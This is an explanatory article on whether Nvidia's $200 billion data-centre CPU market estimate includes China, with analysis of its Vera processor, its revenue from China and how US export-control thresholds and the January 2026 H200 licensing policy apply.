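# China in Nvidia's $200 billion CPU market estimate, and the US export rules that apply to its Vera processor

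## What Nvidia said about China in May 2026

On 23 May 2026, a reporter at Taipei's Songshan airport asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, whether the $200 billion market Nvidia saw for its central processors (CPUs) included China. "I would think so," he answered. Huang had just landed ahead of the Computex trade show, Lee and Blanchard reported for Reuters.

The question was reasonable because Nvidia's best-known products are accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and by that spring it was selling almost none of its advanced ones in China. The US government restricts their export, and the Chinese government has been steering buyers towards domestic makers. But US rules classify chips by what they can do, and a CPU does something different from an accelerator, so Nvidia might still be able to sell CPUs there.

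### The figure and the answer

The $200 billion figure dates from Nvidia's results call on 20 May. According to the transcript, Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress gave it first, saying that the company's new CPU, Vera, "opens a brand new $200 billion TAM for NVIDIA". Huang repeated the line almost word for word when he closed the call, and most press reports credit the figure to him. TAM stands for total addressable market, the spending that a company believes it could compete for, which is a much looser number than a sales forecast. Kress put Nvidia's CPU revenue for the year at nearly $20 billion, about a tenth of that market.

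Neither of them gave a date or a list of countries for the $200 billion, or connected it to China. Kress mentioned China on the call when discussing the H200, an accelerator. She said Washington had approved licences to ship it to Chinese customers, but Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. The company therefore left all Chinese data-centre compute revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter ($91 billion, plus or minus 2%). Taken literally, that exclusion also covers Vera, which is a data-centre CPU, though Kress was talking about the H200. Three days later, Huang included China in the $200 billion estimate, which can't be checked for years.

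That is not a contradiction, given that he also told the reporters in Taipei that the $200 billion was "not today, it's someday" and included all data-centre CPUs. On this reading, his answer was about the scope of the estimate. If it covers data-centre CPUs everywhere, it presumably includes China, which has a great many data centres. In the reports of the exchange, he gives no Chinese share, customer or date, and doesn't say whether Vera would need a US licence. "I would think so" also sounds like an answer worked out on the spot, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia had built the estimate country by country.

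Huang said more about China when discussing accelerators. He told the reporters it would be "terrific" to serve the Chinese market with the H200. In a longer Chinese-language account by 高 for the Taiwanese site ETtoday, *黃仁勳抵台！輝達明年仍強勁增長 曝「台北新辦公室有活動會參加」*, Huang argues that computing power amounts to revenue in the AI era, so adding to China's computing power would be a huge opportunity for Nvidia. That account treats the CPU market as a separate topic. Chang (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang arrives in Taiwan, to meet TSMC's C.C. Wei*, covered the same arrival for Taiwan's Central News Agency and included memory prices and the yogurt drinks Huang handed to fans, but not the CPU answer.

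Several news reports made Huang's answer sound firmer than it was. The Reuters story opened by stating flatly that Huang had said the forecast includes China, and added its own interpretation that this signalled "significant long-term demand"; his actual words came several paragraphs further down. A day later the Pakistani paper The News ran the same text under the headline *Nvidia says its forecast for $200bn CPU market includes China* (2026), which attributed Huang's supposition to the company. By 27 May, TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia targets $200bn CPU market, including China* (2026) said Huang had confirmed that the projection takes potential growth in China into account. The loosest version was probably Miami Herald's *Nvidia sends blunt message on China AI chip demand*, which got the tone wrong and was vague about the product. At least one outlet, Taiwan's Liberty Times, kept the doubt by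 phrasing China's inclusion as a question in its 自由財經 headline, *CPU市場規模6.3兆元包含中國？*.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and Kress became interim chief executive, Nvidia announced that day. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, according to *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* (Martin, 2026), so he and Kress, who gave the forecast, are back in the posts they held in May.

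### Why AI agents need CPUs

A CPU is the general-purpose processor found in every computer. It runs the operating system and ordinary programs, fetches data, and assigns work to other chips. It has a modest number of cores, each good at following a long and unpredictable chain of instructions, in which the result of one step can determine which step comes next.

An accelerator lacks most of that flexibility. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. This suits neural networks, because running one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's accelerators descend from graphics processors and are still called GPUs. Examples include the H200 and the B200, which belongs to the newer Blackwell family.

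In AI data centres, the CPU's main job has usually been to keep the expensive GPUs supplied with data. A chatbot that only answers questions needs the CPU for little else, but AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, need it for more. On the May call, Huang explained this using what developers call a harness, the ordinary software around a model that manages its memory, connects it to tools and keeps track of the job. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, for example, is a harness around the Claude model. The model's "thinking" happens on GPUs, while the harness and most of the tools, such as web browsers and compilers, run on CPUs.

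When an agent fixes a bug in a program, the model, running on GPUs, reads the code and writes a command. The harness, running on a CPU, carries out the command, which may involve opening files, compiling the program or running tests. The results go back to the model, which picks the next command, and this loop may repeat hundreds of times. The agent can't continue until the CPU has finished each command, so a slow CPU delays the whole job. Kress named reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as another source of demand for CPUs. When the trials consist of using software, CPUs have to run that software.

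Huang expected that in the long run there would be billions of agents, each using something like its own PC, as people do now. An analyst had asked him whether this was new work or work taken away from GPUs. His answer amounted to saying that it was new, since every agent needs both a CPU and a GPU. That reasoning seems sound, but the size of the demand is less clear. Huang invited listeners to "pick your favorite number of agents", and he was selling the product.

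Two other statements from the same call suggest less demand for CPUs. Kress said that the largest cloud companies were still moving older workloads, such as search, advertising and recommendations, from CPUs to GPUs. Huang said that Nvidia was working with Cadence and Synopsys, which make chip-design software, and with other firms to get the world's software tools running on GPUs, because agents need faster responses than people do. Each tool that moves to GPUs leaves less work for CPUs. Demand for CPUs can still grow a great deal, but only if the number of agents grows faster than their tools move to GPUs.

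### Vera and the two ways Nvidia sells it

Nvidia aims to meet that demand with Vera, an 88-core data-centre CPU that follows its Grace CPU. Vera is built on the Arm instruction set, the main alternative to the x86 design that Intel and AMD use. Nvidia unveiled Vera in March 2026 and delivered the first batch to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle in the week of the May call, Channel Dive reported.

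Huang said that cloud companies used to want CPUs with as many cores as possible because they rented them out by the core. AI agents instead need each task finished quickly, which he said Vera was designed to do. Kress claimed up to 1.5 times the speed per core of x86 rivals, twice the performance per watt and four times the density per rack. These are Nvidia's own best-case figures.

Nvidia sells Vera in two basic forms. The Vera Rubin system combines it with accelerators of the new Rubin generation, with one Vera for every two Rubins. Nvidia also sells Vera as a standalone CPU, without a GPU. Huang counted four uses on the call, but the other two are variations on the standalone form. Both add a networking chip, one with software for storage and the other with software for security.

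Buyers in the US can choose between the forms of Vera on engineering and price alone, but buyers in China also have to consider US export rules. Any system that contains a Rubin GPU must satisfy the rules for Rubin, even if its CPU raises no concern.

### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exporting commercial technology that also has military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a technical description and a code called the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The exporter finds the entry that matches its product, and the code and the destination together determine whether the sale needs a licence. Advanced computing chips fall under 3A090 and need a licence for China. Less sensitive chips can fall under 3A991 and usually do not need one. If the sale needs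 a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, naming the buyer and the intended use, and BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions.

A chip whose export classification code requires no licence for China can still need one because of who is buying it or how they intend to use it. A US licence permits the sale, but Chinese customers can still decline to buy the chip, and the Chinese government can still block its import.

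In May 2026, Nvidia's H200 accelerator was licensed for export to China. The Blackwell and Rubin families remained barred, according to AFP's *China market for Nvidia AI chips to open 'over time'* (2026). Nvidia cannot sell the Vera Rubin system in China while the bar on Rubin lasts, so any sales there that count towards its $200 billion market estimate would have to be of Vera without the GPUs.

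### Counting a market that had closed

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had held about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). This is his own estimate, and he has an interest in showing how much the controls hurt Nvidia, but nobody disputes that its share has fallen. By the time of his Taipei remark, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, but Reuters could not find any deliveries. eWeek's *Jensen Huang* takes its headline from a CNBC interview in which Huang said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei, the strongest Chinese chipmaker, and advised investors to expect nothing.

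The length of time Huang had in mind partly explains why he still counted China in a forecast that same month. He told Bloomberg Television, in the interview that AFP reported, that Beijing had to decide how much of its market to protect, and that "over time the market will open". Someone who believes that can tell investors to expect nothing from China next quarter and still include it in an estimate for "someday". This reasoning depends mostly on that belief, and he offered little support for it. He had just been to Beijing with President Trump and, by his own account, had not raised the H200 directly with China's leaders.

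The rest of the explanation would have to be that Vera is a different kind of product. Nvidia lost China with accelerators, the chips that US controls target most directly, and a standalone CPU may not meet the technical criteria that trigger those controls. If Vera needs no US export licence, the obstacle on the American side is largely gone, and Huang's four-word answer looks better founded than its brevity suggests. The obstacle on the Chinese side would remain. The H200 is a discouraging precedent, because the US had already approved its sale to China and none had arrived as of that Saturday.

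## What the $200 billion counts, and how much of it could be Chinese

Nvidia appears never to have published a Chinese share of the $200 billion, so even a rough range has to be estimated. Any estimate must first distinguish the $200 billion, which covers spending on every supplier's CPUs, from two forecasts of Nvidia's own revenue on the May call. One is the nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue that Nvidia expected in fiscal 2027, which ends in late January 2027. The other is guidance, the company's forecast of its total revenue for the next quarter.

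### What Nvidia included

Neither Kress nor Huang explained on the call how Nvidia had arrived at $200 billion, and none of the analysts asked. In Taipei, Huang said that it covered all data-centre CPUs and was for "someday", but not whether he meant spending per year. Market estimates are usually annual, and Kress gave the figure right next to one for "this year", which also suggests annual spending. If the $200 billion is a total over several years, every annual figure derived from it below is too high.

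It is also unclear which CPUs the $200 billion includes. Kress and Huang both called this a market that Nvidia had "never addressed before". Nvidia was already selling its Grace CPU in systems with GPUs, so the new market seems to be CPUs sold on their own. But "all data-centre CPUs" would also include those attached to accelerators. The difference matters in China because the bar on Rubin also rules out any Vera attached to it.

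The $200 billion figure is believable. Kress expected annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of the decade, and $200 billion would be 5% to 7% of that. Huang forecast billions of agents, up from a few hundred thousand now. As a rough check, if there were two billion, $200 billion would be $100 of CPU spending per agent. Nvidia made neither calculation in public. The estimate is also uncertain, since doubling the number of agents at $100 each would double the market.

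### The $20 billion of CPU revenue

Nvidia's expected CPU revenue is a firmer number. Kress said the company had "visibility" to it, which in this industry usually means orders or customers' stated plans. But what it covers is unclear. Kress called it "total CPU revenue" in her prepared remarks, but when Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked whether it covered only standalone Veras or also those inside Vera Rubin systems, Huang said it was standalone CPUs.

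The two descriptions are consistent only if Nvidia leaves the CPUs in its GPU systems out of its CPU total, perhaps because it books them as part of the system. Huang's version is probably more reliable because he was answering that exact question. He also told another analyst that Nvidia's forecast of $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin revenue for 2025 to 2027 excluded standalone Vera, and that he expected it to be the second-largest addition to that total. If he was right about the $20 billion, it consists of standalone Vera, the form that Nvidia could most plausibly sell in China.

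Some coverage blurred the difference between the market estimate and the expected revenue. Channel Dive wrote that Nvidia was eyeing "the $200 billion CPU market", which makes a long-run estimate sound like a market that already exists, and then said Vera should bring in $20 billion this year. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, an analyst firm's note on the results, more carefully treated the $200 billion as a signal of where Nvidia expected its next growth, and called how quickly the $20 billion would come in an open question. Nvidia has to win that revenue from AMD, Intel and the Arm-based CPUs that large cloud companies design for themselves.

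Nvidia was more confident six months later. On the November results call, Kress said she expected total CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If fiscal 2027 CPU revenue is near the $20 billion forecast, fiscal 2028 would bring in roughly $40 billion or more, a fifth of the $200 billion. CPU revenue would also grow faster than the company as a whole, for which she forecast growth of about 75%.

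The second "$20 billion" in that headline is a separate figure for the entire Vera Rubin platform's revenue, including GPUs, in a single quarter.

### Whether the forecasts leave out Vera

Guidance is the only one of the three numbers from which Nvidia has explicitly excluded China. In February 2026 Nvidia forecast $78 billion for the quarter to April and told investors it was assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China. It repeated that sentence with its forecasts of $91 billion in May and $108 billion in August. The November forecast was $130 billion, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) quoted the same sentence.

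Whether this excludes Vera depends on what Nvidia means by "data center compute", a term it doesn't define in its results releases. Its revenue figures strongly suggest that the term includes CPUs. Until May, Nvidia divided its data-centre business into compute and networking. Its May 2026 results release reported $60.4 billion in compute revenue and $14.8 billion in networking revenue, which add up to the full data-centre total of $75.2 billion and leave no third category for CPUs. Nvidia also listed Vera among its data-centre products in both May and August, so Vera doesn't belong with the PCs, game consoles, cars and robots that the company reports separately as Edge Computing.

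A standalone Vera therefore almost certainly counts as compute, though Nvidia might book some of the revenue from Vera's storage and security versions, which include a networking chip, under networking. Nvidia's filings describe the relevant business segment as "accelerated computing and networking platforms", which doesn't obviously include a CPU sold without an accelerator. But the only other segment is for graphics products, so Vera must belong to this one.

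So Nvidia's forecasts up to January 2027 assume no sales of Vera to Chinese data centres. But this is weak evidence of what the company expects for Vera, because Nvidia was already using that wording in February, a month before it unveiled the chip. An exclusion written for accelerators seems to have ended up covering the CPU as well.

The exclusion is also more of a planning assumption than a prediction of zero sales. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia shipped China some data-centre chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. They brought in less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion, according to the company's filing for the quarter. Nvidia still kept the exclusion in August.

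Nvidia's forecasts leave out China, and its revenue has so far exceeded the top of the forecast range, at $81.6 billion in the April quarter, $96.2 billion in the July quarter and $115.8 billion in the October quarter. Supply has limited its sales. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported that when the US Commerce Department issued new export controls in November, Kress told investors that demand far exceeded supply and that she expected performance to remain strong. Huang had said in May that Vera Rubin would probably be in short supply for its whole life. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere any CPU it can't sell in China, so the expected doubling of CPU revenue doesn't seem to need Chinese buyers.

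### What Nvidia earns from China now

Nvidia sells almost none of its advanced accelerators in China but still reports substantial revenue from there. The annual figures below come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* (2026), a note to its annual accounts, and the half-year figure comes from its July filing. All include Hong Kong.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
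| Fiscal 2024 (to January 2024) | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 (to January 2025) | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 (to January 2026) | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 (to July 2026) | $12.4 billion | 7% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen much faster than the revenue from China, mainly because sales elsewhere have grown so much. Half-year revenue from China was $12.4 billion, only about 9% below the $13.6 billion of a year earlier. In the April quarter, it fell to $4.6 billion from $9.7 billion a year earlier, when Hopper chips alone had accounted for $4.6 billion, according to Nvidia's filing for the April 2026 quarter. In the July quarter, it nearly doubled from a year earlier to $7.9 billion.

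These numbers count revenue by where Nvidia's direct customers have their headquarters, so they don't measure how much Nvidia ships into China. Nvidia switched to this method from counting by shipping destination during fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia itself, such as a distributor or server maker. The revenue therefore counts as Chinese if a Shenzhen-based company buys Nvidia hardware and installs it in Malaysia, and as Taiwanese if a Taiwanese manufacturer buys it and ships the finished machines to Shanghai.

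The July quarter suggests that this makes a real difference. Without the Hopper shipments, at least $7.0 billion of the $7.9 billion remains. Nvidia's worldwide Edge Computing revenue, which includes all its PC and gaming products, was $7.2 billion that quarter. Chinese companies can hardly have accounted for nearly all of it, so a good part of the $7.0 billion must be data-centre equipment other than Hopper. Nvidia doesn't publish the breakdown, but some may be networking gear, which the exclusion in the guidance doesn't cover, and some is probably hardware that Chinese companies bought for use or resale outside China.

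The $200 billion figure has the same ambiguity. Huang's answer in Taipei doesn't make clear whether "China" means data centres in China or Chinese companies' data centres anywhere, and US export rules can treat the two differently.

### A range for the Chinese share

There is no published figure for China's share of the $200 billion, so the best available method is to apply percentages from elsewhere. The table below does this as an illustration, not a forecast. Two of its percentages are close to China's share of Nvidia's revenue in recent years. The third is the 27% of revenue that Intel, long the main supplier of server CPUs, earned in China in 2023. That figure covers the whole company, including a great many PC processors. The last column assumes that Nvidia wins a tenth of the Chinese market, the same proportion as $20 billion out of $200 billion.

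| Assumed Chinese share | Comparable figure | Chinese part of $200 billion | Nvidia's sales at a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | China's share of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 (9%) | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | China's share of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2024 and 2025 (20% and 19%) | $40 billion | $4 billion |
| 27% | China's share of Intel's revenue in 2023 | $54 billion | $5.4 billion |

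None of these percentages measures Chinese demand for data-centre CPUs. The 9% is probably too low as a guide, because export controls and Beijing's policy had already reduced it, and the controls limit what Nvidia can sell but don't remove the demand. Intel's 27% comes from a period when PCs made up much of its business, and could be too high or too low. About 20% is a reasonable middle guess, but the true figure could easily be outside the range.

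In 2025 Huang put China's market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. The 27% case would make China's CPU market slightly bigger than that, which looks high because AI data centres tend to spend much more on accelerators than on CPUs. It isn't impossible, since the $50 billion was a near-term estimate and the $200 billion is for "someday", by which time both markets may have grown several times over.

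Even in the 10% case, the Chinese CPU market would be worth $20 billion, about as much as Nvidia's revenue from China across all its products in fiscal 2026. But that $20 billion includes rivals' sales. Nvidia's own sales, shown in the last column, would be $2 billion to $5.4 billion. That is 0.5% to 1.3% of its fiscal 2027 revenue, which would be about $424 billion based on three reported quarters and the November forecast. If Nvidia's share of the market doubled to a fifth, in line with the fiscal 2028 forecast, its Chinese CPU sales would still be at most $11 billion.

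### Whether China belongs in the estimate

The case for including China is that a market estimate measures what customers want to buy, and Chinese companies will need CPUs to run AI agents whether or not Nvidia supplies them. Leaving China out would mean guessing at US and Chinese policy years ahead, and policy towards the H200 has already shifted enough to make such guesses unreliable. Investors who want a more cautious view can use Nvidia's separate quarterly forecasts, which exclude Chinese data-centre compute.

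However, a total addressable market is supposed to be one the company could serve. Kress told investors that Vera "opens" the market "for NVIDIA", and many of them probably took this as a claim about sales within reach. They also had no way to subtract China from the figure. Huang's $50 billion estimate may have been right about demand, but it would have badly misled an investor who used it as a guide to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's revenue from China, including gaming and all other products, was $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which covered most of 2025.

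Counting China seems defensible on balance, though Nvidia's failure to give a breakdown is harder to defend. Another part of the estimate is also doubtful. If the $200 billion covers all data-centre CPUs, it includes spending by the large American cloud companies that design their own Arm CPUs, and some of that spending may be as hard for Nvidia to win as anything in China. A Chinese share of 20% would leave $160 billion elsewhere, still four times the CPU revenue that Kress's November statement implies for fiscal 2028.

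## How US rules decide that the H200 and B200 need a licence

Nvidia can count Chinese spending in its $200 billion estimate even if it can't ship to China, but it can sell only the chips that US rules let it export there. For accelerators, the exporter calculates how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, and sometimes also how much silicon it needs to do it, and compares the results with fixed thresholds. The H200 and B200 are both far above the thresholds, so they need a licence for China. Since January 2026, H200 applications have had a realistic chance of approval by BIS, while B200 applications have had almost none.

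### Why the test measures arithmetic

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced computing chips in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It explained its reasoning when it revised the controls a year later (BIS, 2023). It said that China's government wants advanced chips to train AI models, which can help design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. BIS therefore restricts the chips, which are much easier to control than the models.

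Neural networks depend on large numbers of multiplications and additions, so a chip's arithmetic speed is a reasonable guide to how useful it is for AI. The measure is also convenient for regulators, because manufacturers publish it and exporters can look it up without knowing anything about the customer.

Arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of a chip's performance because the chip also has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips. Chips running large models often spend much of their time waiting for these transfers. The H200 has practically the same arithmetic speed as its predecessor, the H100, but runs large models faster because its memory is bigger and quicker.

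The 2022 rule did consider one of these other factors, the speed of a chip's links to other chips. It covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its accelerators for the Chinese market that kept the AI arithmetic but had slower links, so the rule did not cover them. Under the 2023 rule, slower links no longer exempted a chip. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explained that BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and adopted performance density, a measure of how much arithmetic a chip does for its size.

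The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 sets of comments, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could understand its 2022 controls. BIS disagreed, but replaced the four technical sub-paragraphs of 3A090 with two shorter paragraphs, .a and .b, partly to simplify the calculations. The rule that made this change also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to about 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

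### How to score a chip

The full text of 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It defines a chip's total processing performance, or TPP, as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2 in it. Published speeds in "operations per second" usually include that 2 already, so anyone starting from a datasheet can multiply the published speed by the bit length without doubling it again.

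The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, because chips can process shorter numbers faster. Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, the same as one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

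Several parts of the rule prevent a manufacturer from understating a chip's score. The speed used is the theoretical peak, taken as the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts, and the scores of all the processing units on the chip are added together. Some chips can skip zeros in tables that contain many of them, which Nvidia advertises as doubling the speed. The rule favours the manufacturer here, because it counts only the speed for dense tables, where the chip skips nothing.

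Performance density is the TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a large processor may contain several. The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all leading-edge chips. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding memory or cheap silicon from an older process.

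These are the combinations of TPP and density that bring a chip under 3A090:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The last line has no upper limit on TPP, but a chip that reaches 4,800 falls under 3A090.a anyway. A chip that scores below 1,600 falls outside both paragraphs, however high its performance density.

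Density matters only for chips with a mid-range TPP. For example, a hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300-square-millimetre die would have a density of about 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. On a 500-square-millimetre die, its density would be 4.0, which puts it in 3A090.b. On an 800-square-millimetre die, its density would be 2.5, and neither paragraph would apply.

The rules probably treat dense chips more strictly because a company could otherwise divide a powerful accelerator into several small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, and let the customer connect them. Each small chip would be about as dense as the original, so 3A090.a would still cover it unless its TPP were below 1,600. A company could split the design that finely, but the customer would then need a great many chips and a lot of wiring. A chip that relies on a large area of less efficient silicon costs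 more to make and run, so it is less attractive for building a big AI system.

Neither paragraph applies to a chip that scores below 4,800 and is neither designed nor marketed for data centres. This mostly exempts graphics cards for gaming PCs. Because the wording is "designed or marketed", a manufacturer can't escape the control by calling a data-centre chip something else, and advertising a gaming chip to data centres would make it subject to the control.

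A gaming PC chip at 4,800 or above does come under 3A090.a, but it may qualify for a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. Under that exception, the exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China and needs a full licence only if BIS objects. Data-centre chips in 3A090.b can also qualify, but those in 3A090.a can't, so their exporters have to apply for a licence.

### The H200 and B200 scores

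The H200 can do about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia designed and sells the H200 for data centres, so the exception for gaming chips doesn't apply, and the H200 falls under 3A090.a regardless of its density.

A different rule allows a rough check of the 15,800 figure. A November 2026 BIS rule on overseas data centres sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, added up over many chips. TechCrunch calculated that this equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, which is close to 15,800 given the rounding.

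The B200 can do about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 36,000. That is seven and a half times the threshold and more than twice the H200's TPP. But 3A090.a has no higher tier, so the B200 gets the same classification as the H200 and also needs a licence.

Nvidia couldn't bring the H200 below the threshold with a minor change. It would have to cut the chip's arithmetic performance by more than two-thirds just to get its score under 4,800, and the density tests would still apply. An accelerator that met all the limits would be a much weaker product. CPUs do far less large-scale parallel arithmetic, so Vera's score is less certain.

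### The January 2026 policy

For years BIS reviewed licence applications for 3A090 chips bound for China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse an application unless the exporter showed a good reason for an exception. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. He excluded chips from the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, and the coming Rubin generation, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump clears way for Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips* (2025).

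The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review, in which BIS and other agencies consider each application without presuming that they will refuse it. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the memory that holds a model's data while the model runs, and bandwidth is how fast the chip can exchange data with it. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for a weakness of 3A090.a and .b, which don't take memory into account.

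| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | About 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Ceiling | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 | |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

BIS named the H200 and AMD's competing MI325X accelerator as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X is only just below the TPP ceiling, so BIS probably set the ceiling to fit it. The H200 is further below the ceiling. The B200 exceeds both limits, and its TPP would have to fall by more than 40% for it to qualify.

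Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped an H200 to China from Taiwan, the presumption of denial would apply. It would also apply if a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, although the company could get case-by-case review for one in Shanghai. This looks odd, because US officials can presumably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

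Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, defended the change in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry. While lobbying for the change, Huang had argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese competitors. Both arguments depend on the prediction that Chinese companies will stay with American hardware if they can get it. If they use the H200 only until domestic suppliers catch up, the policy gives them computing power with little lasting benefit to the US.

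Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed the sales on military grounds. "It is about the future of military warfare," he said of the chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). BIS cited the same concern for the original controls, and the 2026 rule addresses it mainly by placing conditions on the buyer.

### What an exporter has to prove

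To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that the sale meets many conditions. The first group protects US customers. Exports to China must not delay any US order for the exporter's advanced chips, including orders for other models, or divert factory capacity from making similar or better chips for US users. This condition looks hard for Nvidia to meet, since its executives have repeatedly told investors that demand exceeds supply. BIS has still approved large numbers of H200s, so it must have accepted Nvidia's evidence or interpreted the condition loosely.

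A company also can't ship more of a chip model to China and Macau, measured by total computing power, than 50% of what it has shipped of that model to customers for use in the US. The count starts from the model's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. As US buyers move to newer generations, the American total will stop growing, and so will the number Nvidia can sell to China.

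Other conditions concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that the buyer won't give restricted parties remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter has to list the intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places and describe how the buyer screens its customers. It also has to verify that the buyer won't pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of AI models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application. BIS can check some of this, but it will have trouble finding out what a Chinese data centre does with its chips after delivery.

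The last main condition is easier to enforce. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and other specifications. The laboratory must also be headquartered in the US and have no financial interest in the sale. Testing can confirm that a shipment contains H200s rather than a more powerful chip, but not who will use them.

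BIS expected the new policy to bring in 100 more licence applications a year. The law firm ArentFox Schiff was less sure how many companies would apply. In its guide to the rule, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), it expected licences for exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply".

### The 25% payment

When Trump announced the policy, he said the US government would receive 25% of the revenue from the sales. The January rule doesn't mention a payment. Charging directly for the licence would have been legally risky because the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the controls, prohibits fees for processing an application.

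On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of advanced AI chips intended for customers outside the US, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, but an H200 must be shipped to China from the US to qualify for case-by-case review. Nvidia therefore has to import it first, pay the tariff and have it tested. ArentFox Schiff suggested that the tariff may be how the government takes its share without breaking the law on fees.

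The tariff depends on the value declared at import, which can differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, so it isn't quite the same as a share of revenue. If the declared value equalled the price, $1 billion of sales would bring the US government $250 million. The tariff also comes due before Nvidia knows whether the chips will get through Chinese customs, so the company bears the risk that Beijing will refuse them.

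### What happened to the applications

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies, according to House committee figures in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Companies had applied for 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter. Some of the remaining applications may still have been waiting for a decision.

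Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for about 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether there had been a serious security review. The Pentagon's list is separate from the export rules' definition of a military user, so the approvals didn't automatically break the January conditions, but they suggest that BIS interprets those conditions fairly narrowly.

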